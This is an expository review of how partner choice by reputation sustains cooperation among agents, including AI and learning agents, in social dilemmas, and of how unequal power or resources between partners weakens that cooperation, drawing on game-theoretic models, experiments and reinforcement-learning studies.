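# Cooperation between AI agents of unequal resources when partners are chosen by reputation

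## The games, the idea of reputation, and the ways agents can be unequal

Choosing partners by reputation is one way for agents to keep cooperating when no authority forces them to. Each agent can learn something about how the others have behaved. It then works with those who seem to have behaved well and refuses or leaves the rest. Biologists began to study partner choice as a kind of market in the early 1990s, and most experiments since have given all participants the same means to cooperate.

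Suppose two AI agents prepare market reports for their owners. One works for a large firm, has a big computing budget and can query dozens of paid databases. The other works for a sole trader and has a small budget, but knows one regional market well. Each could check the other's drafts and catch errors the author would miss. Checking uses computing time, so each would rather have its own drafts checked than check the other's. Either could work with other agents instead, and a public log shows who has checked whose drafts and how carefully. What makes the two agents unequal affects whether the log is enough to keep both checking and whether the small trader's agent gets a worthwhile partner.

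### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeatedly

Leave the difference in resources aside for now, and say that a check costs either agent 1 unit and saves the other 3. To cooperate is to pay a cost that benefits the partner. To defect is to withhold that cost while keeping whatever the partner gives. If the two meet once and decide at the same moment, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. A convenient version has the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0:

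| Payoff to the agent | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns one unit more in either column, so two agents who each follow their own interest get 1 apiece when they could have had 3 by cooperating. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* gives a general definition that orders the four payoffs in the same way and also requires twice the reward for mutual cooperation to exceed the sum of the highest and lowest payoffs. Here 6 exceeds 4, so the two agents cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

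The donation game is the same dilemma with explicit costs and benefits. Cooperating costs the giver c and gives the partner b, with b larger than c. With b = 3 and c = 1, each agent earns 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns −1 and the defector earns 3. Adding 1 to every payoff gives the table above. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* points out that adding a constant to all payoffs, or rescaling them, changes at most how fast strategies spread.

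Repetition gives a partner the chance to respond. Let w, the continuation probability, be the chance that the same two agents play another round together; a pair then plays 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Tit-for-tat, the simple strategy that won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each. An agent that always defects takes b from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing after that. Reciprocity therefore pays better when (b − c)/(1 − w) is larger than b, which simplifies to

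w > c/b.

For the two report-writing agents, the threshold for w is one third. At w = 0.5 they can expect two rounds, and a reciprocating pair earns 4 each where a defector would get 3. At w = 0.2 they can expect only 1.25 rounds, so reciprocators earn 2.5 each and defecting is better. The repeated-game payoffs in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* give the same threshold for the 4, 3, 1, 0 version. These results assume equal partners. If one partner can give far more than the other, the stronger one gets little back for what it gives up, and the threshold rises.

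Evolutionary game theory uses such comparisons to predict how whole populations behave. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare newcomer with another strategy can spread. Newcomers must earn less against residents than residents earn against each other or, if those payoffs are equal, residents must earn more against newcomers than newcomers earn against each other. Tit-for-tat passes this test against constant defection when w exceeds c/b. It fails against unconditional cooperators because they earn exactly what it earns. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) explain in *Repeated games with partner choice* that if such cooperators take over by chance, nobody retaliates any more and defectors can spread.

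Replicator equations describe how the shares of strategies in a population change through reproduction or imitation. The share of a strategy that earns more than the average grows at a rate proportional to the gap, and the share of one that earns less shrinks. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) uses these equations to model tit-for-tat against constant defection. When partners are equal, a population of defectors is also stable, whatever w is. Tit-for-tat spreads only if its share already exceeds c(1 − w)/[w(b − c)]. With b = 3 and c = 1, that is half the population at w = 0.5 and about 6% at w = 0.9. So w > c/b is a condition for established reciprocity to resist defectors, but reciprocity may also need a large initial share to spread.

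### Choosing a partner and punishing one

In the repeated game, an agent has one partner, and its only leverage is to treat that partner worse. The two report-writing agents can also read the log and choose a different partner.

Reputation is information about an agent's past conduct that is available to agents who were not its partners. Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021), in *The benefits of being seen to help others*, use the word only for what third parties see for themselves or hear through gossip, not for one partner's private memory of another. Partner choice means selecting, refusing or leaving partners, rather than changing one's behavior toward a partner one cannot leave.

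Reputation can support cooperation without partner choice, and Roberts and colleagues complain that the literature has confused the two routes. In indirect reciprocity, an observer gives something up to help someone who has helped others. In reputation-based partner choice, the observer picks the helper as a partner because it expects to benefit from the partnership. For example, an agent practices indirect reciprocity if it reads the log and rewards the small agent's past diligence by doing a check for it, with nothing asked in return. If it instead proposes a regular exchange of checks, it is choosing a partner and may lose nothing overall.

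Inequality also affects how much a chooser profits from a partner. *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* describes the best partners as those most able and most willing to confer benefits. A log of careful checking is good evidence that an agent is willing, but weaker evidence of how much its next check will be worth.

Punishing and leaving also seem to draw on different judgments, at least in people. In *To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015), one player divided $4 by rolling one of two dice. The selfish die gave the roller everything two times in three and otherwise produced an even split; the fair die had the opposite odds. The other player could see both what the roller intended and what resulted. Of 31 people who could add to or subtract from the roller's money, 14 responded to the choice of die and 14 to the outcome. Of 31 who could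 instead keep the roller or switch to a new one, 24 responded to the choice of die and only 8 to the outcome. The samples are too small for the exact shares to mean much, but the contrast is large and makes sense. Punishment is a way to change what a partner does next, so people may punish even an accident. Someone deciding whether to leave has to predict how the partner will behave, and the partner's intentions are a better guide to that than the result of a roll.

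The two overlap, however. Hammerstein and Noë (2016) observe in *Biological trade and markets* that desertion has much the same controlling effect on the partner left behind as retaliation. How much desertion hurts that partner depends on its outside option, which is what it can expect to get after leaving or being refused.

Cheats can also exploit the freedom to leave. Graser and colleagues let strategies evolve in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which either player may walk away after any round and nobody knows a stranger's history. Tit-for-tat is no longer an equilibrium in this game, because a newcomer can defect in the first round, leave, and do the same to the next partner. The cooperative strategies that can be equilibria begin each new partnership with one or more rounds of defection and cooperate only with a partner who stays. Even so, average cooperation across the simulated conditions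 was 42% higher with the option to leave than without it. That figure depends on the range of benefits and continuation probabilities covered, but the option did not lower cooperation in any combination. Cooperation rose partly because dependable agents stay paired with each other while the rest keep returning to the pool of strangers. *Game theory in biology* notes that better detection of cheats or a cost of switching can counter the hit-and-run tactic, and a shared record of conduct is one way to detect cheats.

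### Ways of being unequal

"Power" and "inequality" cover several differences that studies often run together.

| Inequality in | What differs | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment | The resources an agent has available to contribute | The firm's agent has more computing time to spend |
| Productivity | The value that each unit contributed creates | An hour of its checking catches more errors |
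| Ability to benefit a partner | How much the partner gains from one act of cooperation | Its check saves the other 5 units; a check in return saves it 1 |
| Ability to win a conflict | Who prevails, or loses less, if both retaliate | It can sit out a long dispute |
| Freedom to leave | The value of the outside option | Other agents are eager to work with it |
| Skill at bargaining | The share of a joint gain an agent secures when terms are open | It gets better terms from the same position |

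Some of these inequalities produce others. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* (Stallen, Snijder and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which pairs of people played a public goods game. In this game, players contribute to a common pot, the contributions are multiplied, and everyone shares the result. Each person had an endowment of 75 or 25 units and a productivity of 1.7 or 1.3, which multiplied their contribution, and each pair split its pot equally. A full contribution was therefore worth 63.75 units to the partner when the contributor had both the higher endowment and the higher productivity, but only 16.25 when the contributor had neither.

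Endowment changes only the size of the exchange between partners, while productivity also changes its cost-to-benefit ratio. At a productivity of 1.7, a contributed unit costs the giver 0.15 after its own share of the return and brings the partner 0.85, a ratio of about 0.18. At 1.3, the figures are 0.35 and 0.65, and the ratio is about 0.54. By the w > c/b rule, two highly productive partners could sustain reciprocity with a 20% chance of meeting again, while two less productive ones would need a chance above about 54%, however rich they were.

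A finding about one kind of inequality may not hold for another, or even for the same kind in a different game. The clearest evidence comes from *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (2026). Wang, Hilbe and Zhang assigned 1,104 people to pairs, with no choice of partner, and varied endowment and productivity separately. When returns rose in proportion to contributions, pairs whose richer player was also more productive gave about 70% of their endowments, as much as equal pairs did, and gained the most overall. When the richer player was less productive, contributions fell to about 55%.

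Wang and colleagues then changed the reward, so that players received a fixed sum if their joint contributions reached a target and nothing otherwise. Now pairs with unequal endowments reached the target less often and gained less, regardless of which player was more productive. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because rich and poor players can disagree about what is fair. A player with 36 units may think both should contribute equal amounts, while a player with 12 may think they should contribute equal proportions. In the early rounds, many pairs missed the target or overshot it.

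Unequal power to punish also has mixed effects. In experiments that Colnaghi and colleagues review, it raised cooperation when players could choose how much to invest, but not when they could only cooperate or defect. In their own model, "power" instead means the size of the benefit an agent can give its partner.

### Cooperation, inclusion and shares

Whether partner choice succeeds depends on whether we measure how often agents cooperate, who is included, or how the gains are shared. Stallen and colleagues measured all three. Contributions, the usual measure of success, held up over 24 rounds when people could rank the types of partner they wanted, but declined when the experimenters assigned partners. However, people with low endowment and low productivity failed to get their preferred type of partner in 75% of rounds. Earnings were also far more unequal with choice. The Gini index, which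 is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything, was 0.44 with choice and 0.24 without, while total earnings did not detectably differ. Participants saw each other's type but not each other's record, so the experiment doesn't show how far a good reputation could have made up for a low endowment.

A low rate of defection can coincide with no cooperation. In the mid-1990s, Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues, in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, let simple programs evolve while choosing and refusing partners. Most populations reached nearly full cooperation. Where the programs tolerated no defection, or where the penalty for isolation was small, some populations ended with every program refusing all the others.

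### The agents in the studies

The evidence comes from four kinds of agent, and a result for one is at best a hint about the others. Evolving strategies, like those of Graser and colleagues, are rules that spread or die out according to what they earn. They show which behavior can survive under given payoffs, but unlike people, they don't reason or mind being cheated. People also have ideas of fairness that affect what they contribute, as the disagreements over whether to contribute equal amounts or equal proportions suggest. Reinforcement learners are programs that adjust their behavior by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. When several learn independently in a one-shot dilemma, they tend to settle on defection.

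Language-model agents can play a game from a plain-language description of its rules, without any training on that game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models on four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round with no added mechanism, all six models, large and small, always defected. The paper also separately tested repeated play with the same partner and reputation, where models met a new partner each round and could see that partner's past games. Models in the reputation condition could see a partner's bad record but could not refuse to play with that partner, so they could respond only by defecting.

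## Why choosing partners by reputation sustains cooperation among equals

Suppose for now that the two report-writing agents are equals, as in the basic game, and that dozens of similar agents use the same log. Whether an agent does the next check can affect its later earnings because other agents observe what it does, rank it against the alternatives, and choose or refuse it as a partner. It then earns whatever its partnerships bring. If any of these steps fails, its choice has no effect on later earnings and the agent is back in the one-shot game, where defecting is better.

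### From an act to its consequences

The agent gives up resources only at the first step, if it chooses to spend a unit on checking. Its partner always knows what it chose. But the partner is only one of dozens of agents, so most of the reward for good conduct has to come from agents outside the pair. Observability is the share of interactions that these outsiders can see. It is complete if the log is public and accurate, but it can be far lower otherwise.

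Observers then need an assessment rule to turn what they saw into a reputation. One of the simplest is an image score, which rises by one when an agent cooperates and falls by one when it defects. Designers usually supply the rule, but learning agents can also develop one themselves. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained groups of ten agents that began with no opinion of each other and shared their assessments with neighbors. Guided only by their earnings, the agents developed a common way of scoring conduct and cooperated based on those scores. They were paired at random, so the study didn't test whether agents would use the scores to choose partners.

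In a public goods game simulated by Vilone, Giardini and Paolucci (2014) in *Partner selection supports reputation-based cooperation in a Public Goods Game*, reputation supported more cooperation when groups also used it to choose members. Each group had fixed members in three quarters of its places and recruited the rest from outside. All agents had public image scores and considered them when deciding whether to contribute. When groups recruited at random, cooperation ended up lower than in a population with no fixed groups. When groups admitted only candidates with a positive score, unless there were none, the whole population was cooperating within about ten generations, even in groups of 20. Agents earned more by belonging to more groups, and a good score now improved their chances of being admitted.

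### When defection stops paying

Take the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, and an agent in good standing whose partner is about to cooperate. Cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 4, so cheating gains 1, once. Let q be the chance that the agents it would otherwise work with see the defection, and let n be the number of rounds for which they then shun it. A shunned agent has only other defectors to play with. Each round of mutual defection earns it 1 where it could have had 3, a loss of 2. The expected loss is therefore 2qn, and defection pays only when

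2qn < 1.

The table gives the expected net gain from one defection, 1 − 2qn.

| Chance of being seen (q) | Shunned for 1 round | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | Break-even n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −9 | −39 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −4 | −19 | 1 |
| 0.1 | +0.8 | 0 | −3 | 5 |
| 0.02 | +0.96 | +0.8 | +0.2 | 25 |

With a fully public log, one round of shunning is enough to sustain cooperation. If others see only one defection in ten, they have to shun the defector for more than five rounds. The result depends only on the chance that a defection is seen (q) multiplied by the number of rounds of shunning (n), so long memories can make up for poor observation.

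The same condition applies to an agent that cheats at every opportunity. It stays in good standing for 1/q rounds on average, earning 4 in each, and then earns 1 in each of the next n rounds. Its average per round is (4 + qn)/(1 + qn), which exceeds the cooperator's 3 only if 2qn is below 1.

The threshold for reciprocity in the repeated game, w > c/b, is a special case of the threshold for reputation. Let w now be the chance that the agent plays another round with anyone, so it can expect w/(1 − w) further rounds. If everybody hears of a defection (q = 1) and nobody forgives it, n equals w/(1 − w). With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, defection then stops being worthwhile once w exceeds one third, which is c/b, the same threshold as for tit-for-tat. The threshold rises to one half at q = 0.5 and to five sixths at q = 0.1. When q is 1, the requirement is much easier to meet than it is for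 tit-for-tat, because the agent only has to meet any partner who knows about the defection, rather than the same partner again. In a large population where any two agents seldom play twice, reputation can deter cheating that reciprocity would not.

The calculation makes three simplifying assumptions. It assumes that news of a defection reaches either all possible partners or none, though in practice news spreads from one agent to the next. It counts later rounds as much as the present one. It also assumes that the record is never wrong. If cooperators sometimes get bad marks too, agents are deterred only by the extra risk of a bad mark that comes from defecting.

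The loss of 2 per round also depends on what a shunned agent can do instead. An agent that finds no partner and earns 0 loses 3 per round, which makes the deterrent stronger, while one that can find cooperators who don't know its reputation may lose nothing. Some agents may also be able to earn more by abstaining than by mutual defection. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* reviews models in which players have this option. Cooperators, defectors and abstainers can then coexist, but they usually replace one another in an endless cycle.

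### Proving oneself to a stranger

If q is zero, shunning deters nobody, however long it lasts, because nobody knows whom to shun. Graser and colleagues modeled this case, in which hit-and-run cheats undermine any strategy that cooperates from the first round. The simplest cooperative strategy that can withstand them defects in the first round with any new partner, cooperates from the second round on, and leaves if the partner defects after the first round. Both sides defect in the first round, so an agent can show good faith only by staying. Game theorists call this opening the trust-building phase.

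If outside events separate a pair after any round with probability 0.2 and everyone plays this strategy, one round in five is the first of a partnership, and agents average 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6 per round. A permanent defector among them earns 1 in the first round and 4 in the second, if there is one, and then its partner leaves. It earns an average of 4.2 over an average of 1.8 rounds, or about 2.33 per round, so it does worse than the others. As before, the defector gains 1 by cheating and then loses 2, but now the loss comes from the opening round with its next partner, who doesn't need to know anything about the defector. Honest agents also go through the opening round with each new partner, so they average 2.6 instead of 3. With these payoffs, the strategy stops deterring defection if the probability that a pair stays together after each round is below 0.5.

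One round of trust-building may not be enough when the gain from cheating is larger. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, analyzed agents that follow a fixed sequence of moves and restart it whenever their moves differ. For very patient agents, the number of opening defections must exceed the one-time gain from cheating divided by the loss from a round of mutual defection. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, that ratio is one half, so one opening defection is enough. If the highest payoff is 5, the ratio is 1 and the sequence needs two. Populations in this model also tended to settle on longer openings than the payoffs required, because more starting mixtures of strategies lead to the longer openings.

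An agent whose partner defects can also stay and retaliate. Graser and colleagues compared the strategy above, which leaves after a defection, with one that opens the same way but responds to a later defection by staying and defecting for good. While defectors are rare, retaliating limits them better because it keeps a defector with a partner that gives it nothing, whereas leaving frees the defector to cheat someone else. Retaliation loses this advantage as defectors become more common, because cooperating pairs stay out of the pool of strangers and a defector who returns to it mostly meets other defectors. In populations that mixed these two strategies with agents that always defect, leaving did better than retaliating wherever cooperation eventually won.

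Cooperation in these simulations regularly collapsed completely, because agents that never leave a defector can spread by chance, as unconditional cooperators can among tit-for-tat players. But the option to leave also made cooperation recover faster. Among constant defectors, leaving after every round doesn't lower an agent's payoff, so agents that do so can become common by chance. Two newcomers that both stay can then begin to cooperate, even where partnerships tend to be short.

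### Ratings with and without a choice

Graser and colleagues let agents choose partners but gave them no reputations. In *Partner selection supported by opaque reputation promotes cooperative behavior*, Capraro, Giardini and colleagues (2018) gave people reputations and varied whether anyone would use them to choose a partner. The players, recruited from an online labor market, each received 10 cents and either kept it or gave it to a partner, who received double.

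Ratings alone had no visible effect on cooperation. The 95 players who knew that their partner would see their decision and rate it from one to five stars cooperated about as often as the 96 players whom nobody rated. Another 96 also learned that the researchers would rank players by rating and choose from the top of the list for a rewarding task, but they cooperated no more than the others. With groups of this size, the study could have missed a small effect, but not one as large as the effect described next.

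In the last experiment, 227 people played an ordinary game and then a second one in which another player would rate their decision, and a third would pick a partner for a further game from a list of five people with different ratings. Among those who had a random partner in the first game, 20 of the 49 who had defected now cooperated. Among those who had picked their first partner by star rating, 16 of 53 did. Only three of the 124 people who had cooperated in the first game defected in the second. Cooperation rose from 53% to 69% in the random-partner group and from 57% to 70% in the group that had picked partners.

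Some of the rise may come from playing twice, since no group played a second game without the prospect of selection. Capraro and colleagues acknowledge that the promised further game never took place, and players who suspected this had less reason to change, which probably made the rise smaller. The vague prospect of an invitation from the researchers had not changed how anyone played, so it seems to matter that people can see how a rating leads to a partner.

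When players could choose a partner, 75% picked the one with five stars. But players treated a five-star partner no better than one with three stars or no rating, though they cooperated much less with a one-star partner. A high rating therefore helped a player get chosen but didn't lead others to treat them better, which fits partner choice better than indirect reciprocity. These ratings were made up, however, and supposedly came from an earlier test that the instructions didn't describe. Players may have believed bad ratings more readily than good ones.

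### Programs that learn whom to choose

Reinforcement learners start without a strategy or any concern for their reputation. Work on partner choice among such programs begins with *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019). Its agents used Q-learning. Each kept a running estimate of the reward from every action in every situation, usually took the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tried another at random. An agent's only reward was its own payoff, again 4, 3, 1 or 0. In each round, each agent saw the others' latest moves and picked one agent as its partner, which could not refuse.

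Since an agent knew only its partner's last move, it could learn just four ways to play: always cooperate, always defect, copy that move, or do the opposite. Copying is tit-for-tat, except that the partner may have made that move against another agent, so an agent that copies can punish a partner for defecting against others.

Agents that could choose their partners learned to cooperate only after they had learned to defect. At first they picked partners more or less at random, so how an agent played didn't affect who picked it, and nearly all learned to defect. By about episode 2,500, they had become better at finding partners who had just cooperated, and they exploited them. Exploitation began to fall around episode 5,000, as agents learned to defect against partners whose last move was a defection. By episode 10,000, nine in ten of the agents picked had cooperated in their previous game,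 and mutual cooperation had become the most common outcome. After about 15,000 episodes, it had stabilized as the large majority of outcomes, and most agents were playing tit-for-tat. Agents that were paired at random instead of choosing partners learned to defect and continued to do so throughout.

The ability to choose partners did not produce cooperation until agents also learned to retaliate, because no agent could refuse a game. A defector could keep picking cooperators, and they could deter it only by defecting against it. A cooperator earns 0 from each agent that exploits it, so it benefits from its reputation only when some of the agents that pick it cooperate.

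The exact payoffs may matter more in this model than they usually do, because reputation affects how often an agent plays. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't affect the outcome when all agents play equally often. In the donation-game version, a cooperator would earn −1 from each visit by an exploiter, so cooperators might not last until the others learned to retaliate.

Retaliation also put agents at a disadvantage. After punishing a defector, an agent had a defection as its own latest move, and fewer others picked it in the next round. Agents that always cooperated avoided this disadvantage but still benefited when others punished defectors. While tit-for-tat was spreading, they earned more than the agents playing it. Anastassacos and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs enough agents to share the burden of excluding defectors. Cooperation also depended on how much the agents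 experimented at random. They never reached the cooperative phase if they experimented too little, and if they experimented too much they reached it sooner but cooperated less.

A mathematical analysis helps explain why choice is of so little use at the start. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, studied learners that each have some probability of cooperating and shift it toward whatever has earned more. Pairs stay together only if both cooperated. If all agents cooperate with the same probability, a new partner is no better or worse than the old one, so it isn't worth cooperating to keep a partner. When agents differ, those who cooperate hold on to partners who are better than average. In episodes of two rounds, the average agent moves toward cooperation if

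b × V > 2c,

where V is the variance of the cooperation probabilities across the population. Longer episodes make the condition easier to meet. If pairs always stay together or always split up, cooperation disappears from any starting point.

The condition also limits how far cooperation can rise. In this model the population becomes more cooperative but never fully so, because agents become more alike as they improve, and there is less to gain from keeping a good partner. These learners cannot reciprocate, which may partly explain why Anastassacos and colleagues' tit-for-tat players reached higher levels of cooperation.

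### How much others need to see

Those tit-for-tat players knew everyone's last move, so q was 1. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues removed most of that knowledge. They trained populations of 30 Q-learners with the same payoffs and the same right to pick a partner who could not refuse.

In the most restrictive version, an agent knew only the last move that each of the others had made against it. Fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. The figure rose above 40% when the chosen partner, as well as the agent that chose it, updated its view of whom to pick in future, but exploitation remained the most common outcome. Agents kept to the few partners they knew, picking on average only 1.5 different ones per episode. When one of these partners changed its behavior, they knew little about the alternatives, and most of the population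 ended up always defecting.

Leung and colleagues then let one randomly chosen agent watch each game and remember both moves. This was enough to make mutual cooperation the most common outcome after 12,500 episodes, and from episode 17,000 it made up over 90% of outcomes, averaged over 20 simulations. Agents now picked 4.26 different partners per episode. Tit-for-tat players in particular attracted far more partners than before, and their success made constant defection a poor strategy.

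A single witness per game can have a large effect because habitual defection is much easier to detect than a single defection. If the witness comes from the 28 agents who aren't playing, each has about a 3.6% chance of seeing a given game. By the 2qn rule, an agent that did see a defection would have to hold it against the defector for more than 14 rounds. But after 20 games with a new witness drawn each time, about half of the other agents will have seen a constant defector at least once, besides those it has played against.

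The same arithmetic fits the results from larger populations. With 50 agents, the chance that a given outsider sees a game falls to about 2%, and mutual cooperation fell to about 85%. A second witness brings the chance back to 4%, and cooperation returned to above 90%. The number of witnesses probably has to grow with the population, though Leung and colleagues tested only 20 to 50 agents. Cooperation stayed below 80% when agents learned faster or experimented more, because more of them became unconditional cooperators, which do nothing to hold defectors back.

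More information does not always increase cooperation, however. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 agents that could choose partners and see their past moves. In some runs, agents could also identify each partner. When they saw a partner's identity but only its last move, mutual cooperation dropped below 30%. Without the identity, cooperation was significantly higher and varied little whether agents saw one, five or ten past moves. With the identity and at least five past moves, it was back above 50%.

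The likely reason is that one cooperative move looks the same from an unconditional cooperator as from a tit-for-tat player. A defector that can't tell them apart risks retaliation whenever it tries to exploit someone. Once it can recognize individuals, it can seek out those who never retaliate and avoid the others. A reputation record can therefore encourage cheating by helping defectors find easy victims, as well as deter it by exposing defectors to possible partners.

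### First encounters between learners

Learning agents can also cooperate without any record of how strangers have behaved. In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) trained 20 Q-learners with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in episodes of 20 rounds. Agents could not choose their partners, but either partner could end the partnership after each round. Both were then randomly assigned new partners from those available, about whom they knew nothing. Each agent learned one policy for first encounters and another for all later rounds with the same partner.

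Within 100 episodes, the agents had learned to defect against strangers. Many also learned to stay with the same partner afterwards, since anyone new would defect too, and they could at least respond to the behavior of a partner they knew. Others learned a hit-and-run tactic and left partners who had cooperated at the first meeting. The policy for later rounds took far longer to develop. Between episodes 10,000 and 100,000, leaving defectors and staying with cooperators became the most common rule in those rounds. Only after that did tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation replace defection. Mutual cooperation eventually reached about 75%. When partners were reassigned at random every round, defection took over.

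This is the trust-building phase that Graser and colleagues found in evolving strategies, but here it arose through individual trial and error. It accounts for only a small part of the missing 25%, because a pair that stayed together for the whole episode would lose just one round in 20 to the opening defection. The rest comes from agents that kept defecting and from partnerships that kept breaking up, with about a quarter of agents changing partners in any given round.

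Under the restart model, agents with these payoffs should defect twice before cooperating, yet most defected only once. Russell and colleagues suggest that leaving hurts an agent more in a population than in a game that two players restart, because the agent may go through several bad partners before it finds a good one. When they let the agents learn separate policies for the first, second and later rounds, most did defect twice before cooperating. But this flexibility lowered mutual cooperation to about 60% after 10 million episodes. The agents had more ways to behave and found it harder to tell lasting partners from exploitable ones.

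The learners with a witness at each game reached over 90% mutual cooperation, compared with 75% for those without one. The two studies used different payoffs and different rules for forming pairs, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the witness. But it is consistent with the theory that a good agent can start cooperating at once when strangers have a visible record, rather than having to prove itself again to each new partner.

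### Partners of equal worth

In all of these models and experiments, one act of cooperation is worth the same whoever performs it. In the studies by Anastassacos and colleagues and by Leung and colleagues, learners could judge a partner by its last move alone because there was nothing else to know about it. The 2qn rule relies on the same assumption when it leaves out any loss from shunning, since an agent that turns away a defector loses nothing if the next cooperator is just as good.

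Now suppose each check by the firm's agent saves its partner 5 units, while each check by a small trader's agent saves its partner 2. If the firm's agent does only half the checks it owes, it still provides 2.5 units per round on average, more than the small trader's agent provides by doing every check. An agent that picks partners by their record of cooperation will choose the small trader's agent and earn less than it would with the firm's. But if agents pick partners by how much they deliver, the firm's agent can skip every other check without losing its partners.

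## How unequal power weakens cooperation between fixed partners

Suppose now that the firm's agent and the small trader's agent cannot choose their partners because their owners have assigned them to each other, and nobody else reads the log. Each can still respond to the other's missed check by withholding its own. That is enough to sustain cooperation between equals who are likely to meet again, but it may not be when one partner's help is worth much more than the other's.

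### The stronger partner's threshold

In Colnaghi and colleagues' version of the donation game, a high-power agent gives its partner (1 + α)b when it cooperates, and a low-power agent gives (1 − α)b. The power asymmetry, α, is 0 for equal partners and approaches 1 as the gap widens. Cooperating has the same cost, c, for both agents. A cooperating pair produces 2b whatever the value of α, so α changes how the benefits are divided but not their total.

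The high-power agent receives the smaller benefit. Reciprocating with a tit-for-tat partner therefore pays it better than exploiting that partner once when

[(1 − α)b − c]/(1 − w) > (1 − α)b.

This simplifies to

w > c/[(1 − α)b].

The same steps for the low-power agent give w > c/[(1 + α)b], which is easier to meet. Cooperation therefore depends on the high-power agent's threshold. With b = 1 and c = 0.4, the thresholds are:

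| α | High-power agent receives | w it needs | Low-power agent receives | w it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.6 | 0.25 |

At α = 0.5, the pair must expect at least five rounds together for cooperation to be worthwhile, while agents of equal power need fewer than two. At α = 0.6, the high-power agent gives up 0.4 to receive 0.4, so no number of future rounds makes cooperating worthwhile for it. The pair would still gain 1.2 per round by cooperating, but the low-power agent would get all of it.

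For the two report-writing agents, a check uses 1 unit. If the firm's agent saves its partner 5 units per check and gets back 2, it has reason to cooperate only if w is above 0.5, while the small trader's agent only needs w above 0.2. If the firm's agent gets back only 1, it has no reason to cooperate at any w.

The agent with more power is the one tempted to defect, because it loses less when cooperation ends. Defecting saves either agent 0.4 per round, but at α = 0.5, the low-power agent loses 1.1 per round without cooperation and the high-power agent loses only 0.1. Colnaghi and colleagues contrast this with the saying that power corrupts. In their model, the high-power agent defects because its partner has too little to offer, not because of its character.

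Unequal power also makes reciprocity harder to establish in a population of defectors. In the model, high-power agents benefit from reciprocating only if the share of reciprocators among low-power agents exceeds c(1 − w)/(w[(1 − α)b − c]). With w = 0.9, this threshold is about 7% when partners are equal and 44% when α = 0.5. At α = 0.5, low-power agents need only 4% of high-power agents to reciprocate.

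### Treating strong and weak partners differently

An agent that can tell how powerful its partner is might do better by taking that into account. To test this, Colnaghi and colleagues let power vary between partnerships. Half of an agent's partnerships are with equals, a quarter with stronger agents and a quarter with weaker ones. In each of these situations, an agent plays either tit-for-tat or constant defection, which makes eight possible strategies, six of which depend on power.

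In the Prisoner's Dilemma, strategies that ignore power nearly always do best. Reciprocating only with equals and reciprocating only with unequals are each evolutionarily stable under some conditions. But when Colnaghi and colleagues calculated how often finite populations would settle on each strategy, reciprocating only with unequals was never the most common, and reciprocating only with equals was the most common only in populations of 500 or more, within a narrow range of w. Populations mostly defected against everyone when w was low and reciprocated with everyone when it was high.

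The snowdrift game gives a different result. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and both can go home if either clears it. Each would prefer the other to do all the shoveling, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In Colnaghi and colleagues' version, clearing the road takes 2c of effort, which the drivers split if both work. A low-power agent again gains (1 + α)b from a cleared road, and a high-power agent gains (1 − α)b.

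With b = 1, c = 0.4 and α = 0.5, clearing the road alone reduces an agent's payoff by 0.8. A low-power agent that does so still gains 0.7, because the cleared road is worth 1.5 to it. A high-power agent would lose 0.3. So the weak partner benefits from cooperating even with a defector, and the strong partner can leave the work to it. Agents that reciprocate with equal or stronger partners and defect against weaker ones do best in this game at low to intermediate values of w. At higher values, agents that reciprocate with everyone do better. One likely reason is that a strong agent can free-ride on a tit-for-tat partner only once before the partner copies its defection, while the gains from mutual cooperation grow with the expected number of rounds.

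In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a weak agent that cooperates with a defector loses 0.4 and gets nothing in return, so it does better to defect too. Agents that defect against weaker partners benefit only if those partners still cooperate, but natural selection removes weak agents that cooperate with defectors. In an unequal pair, therefore, either both agents end up cooperating or neither does.

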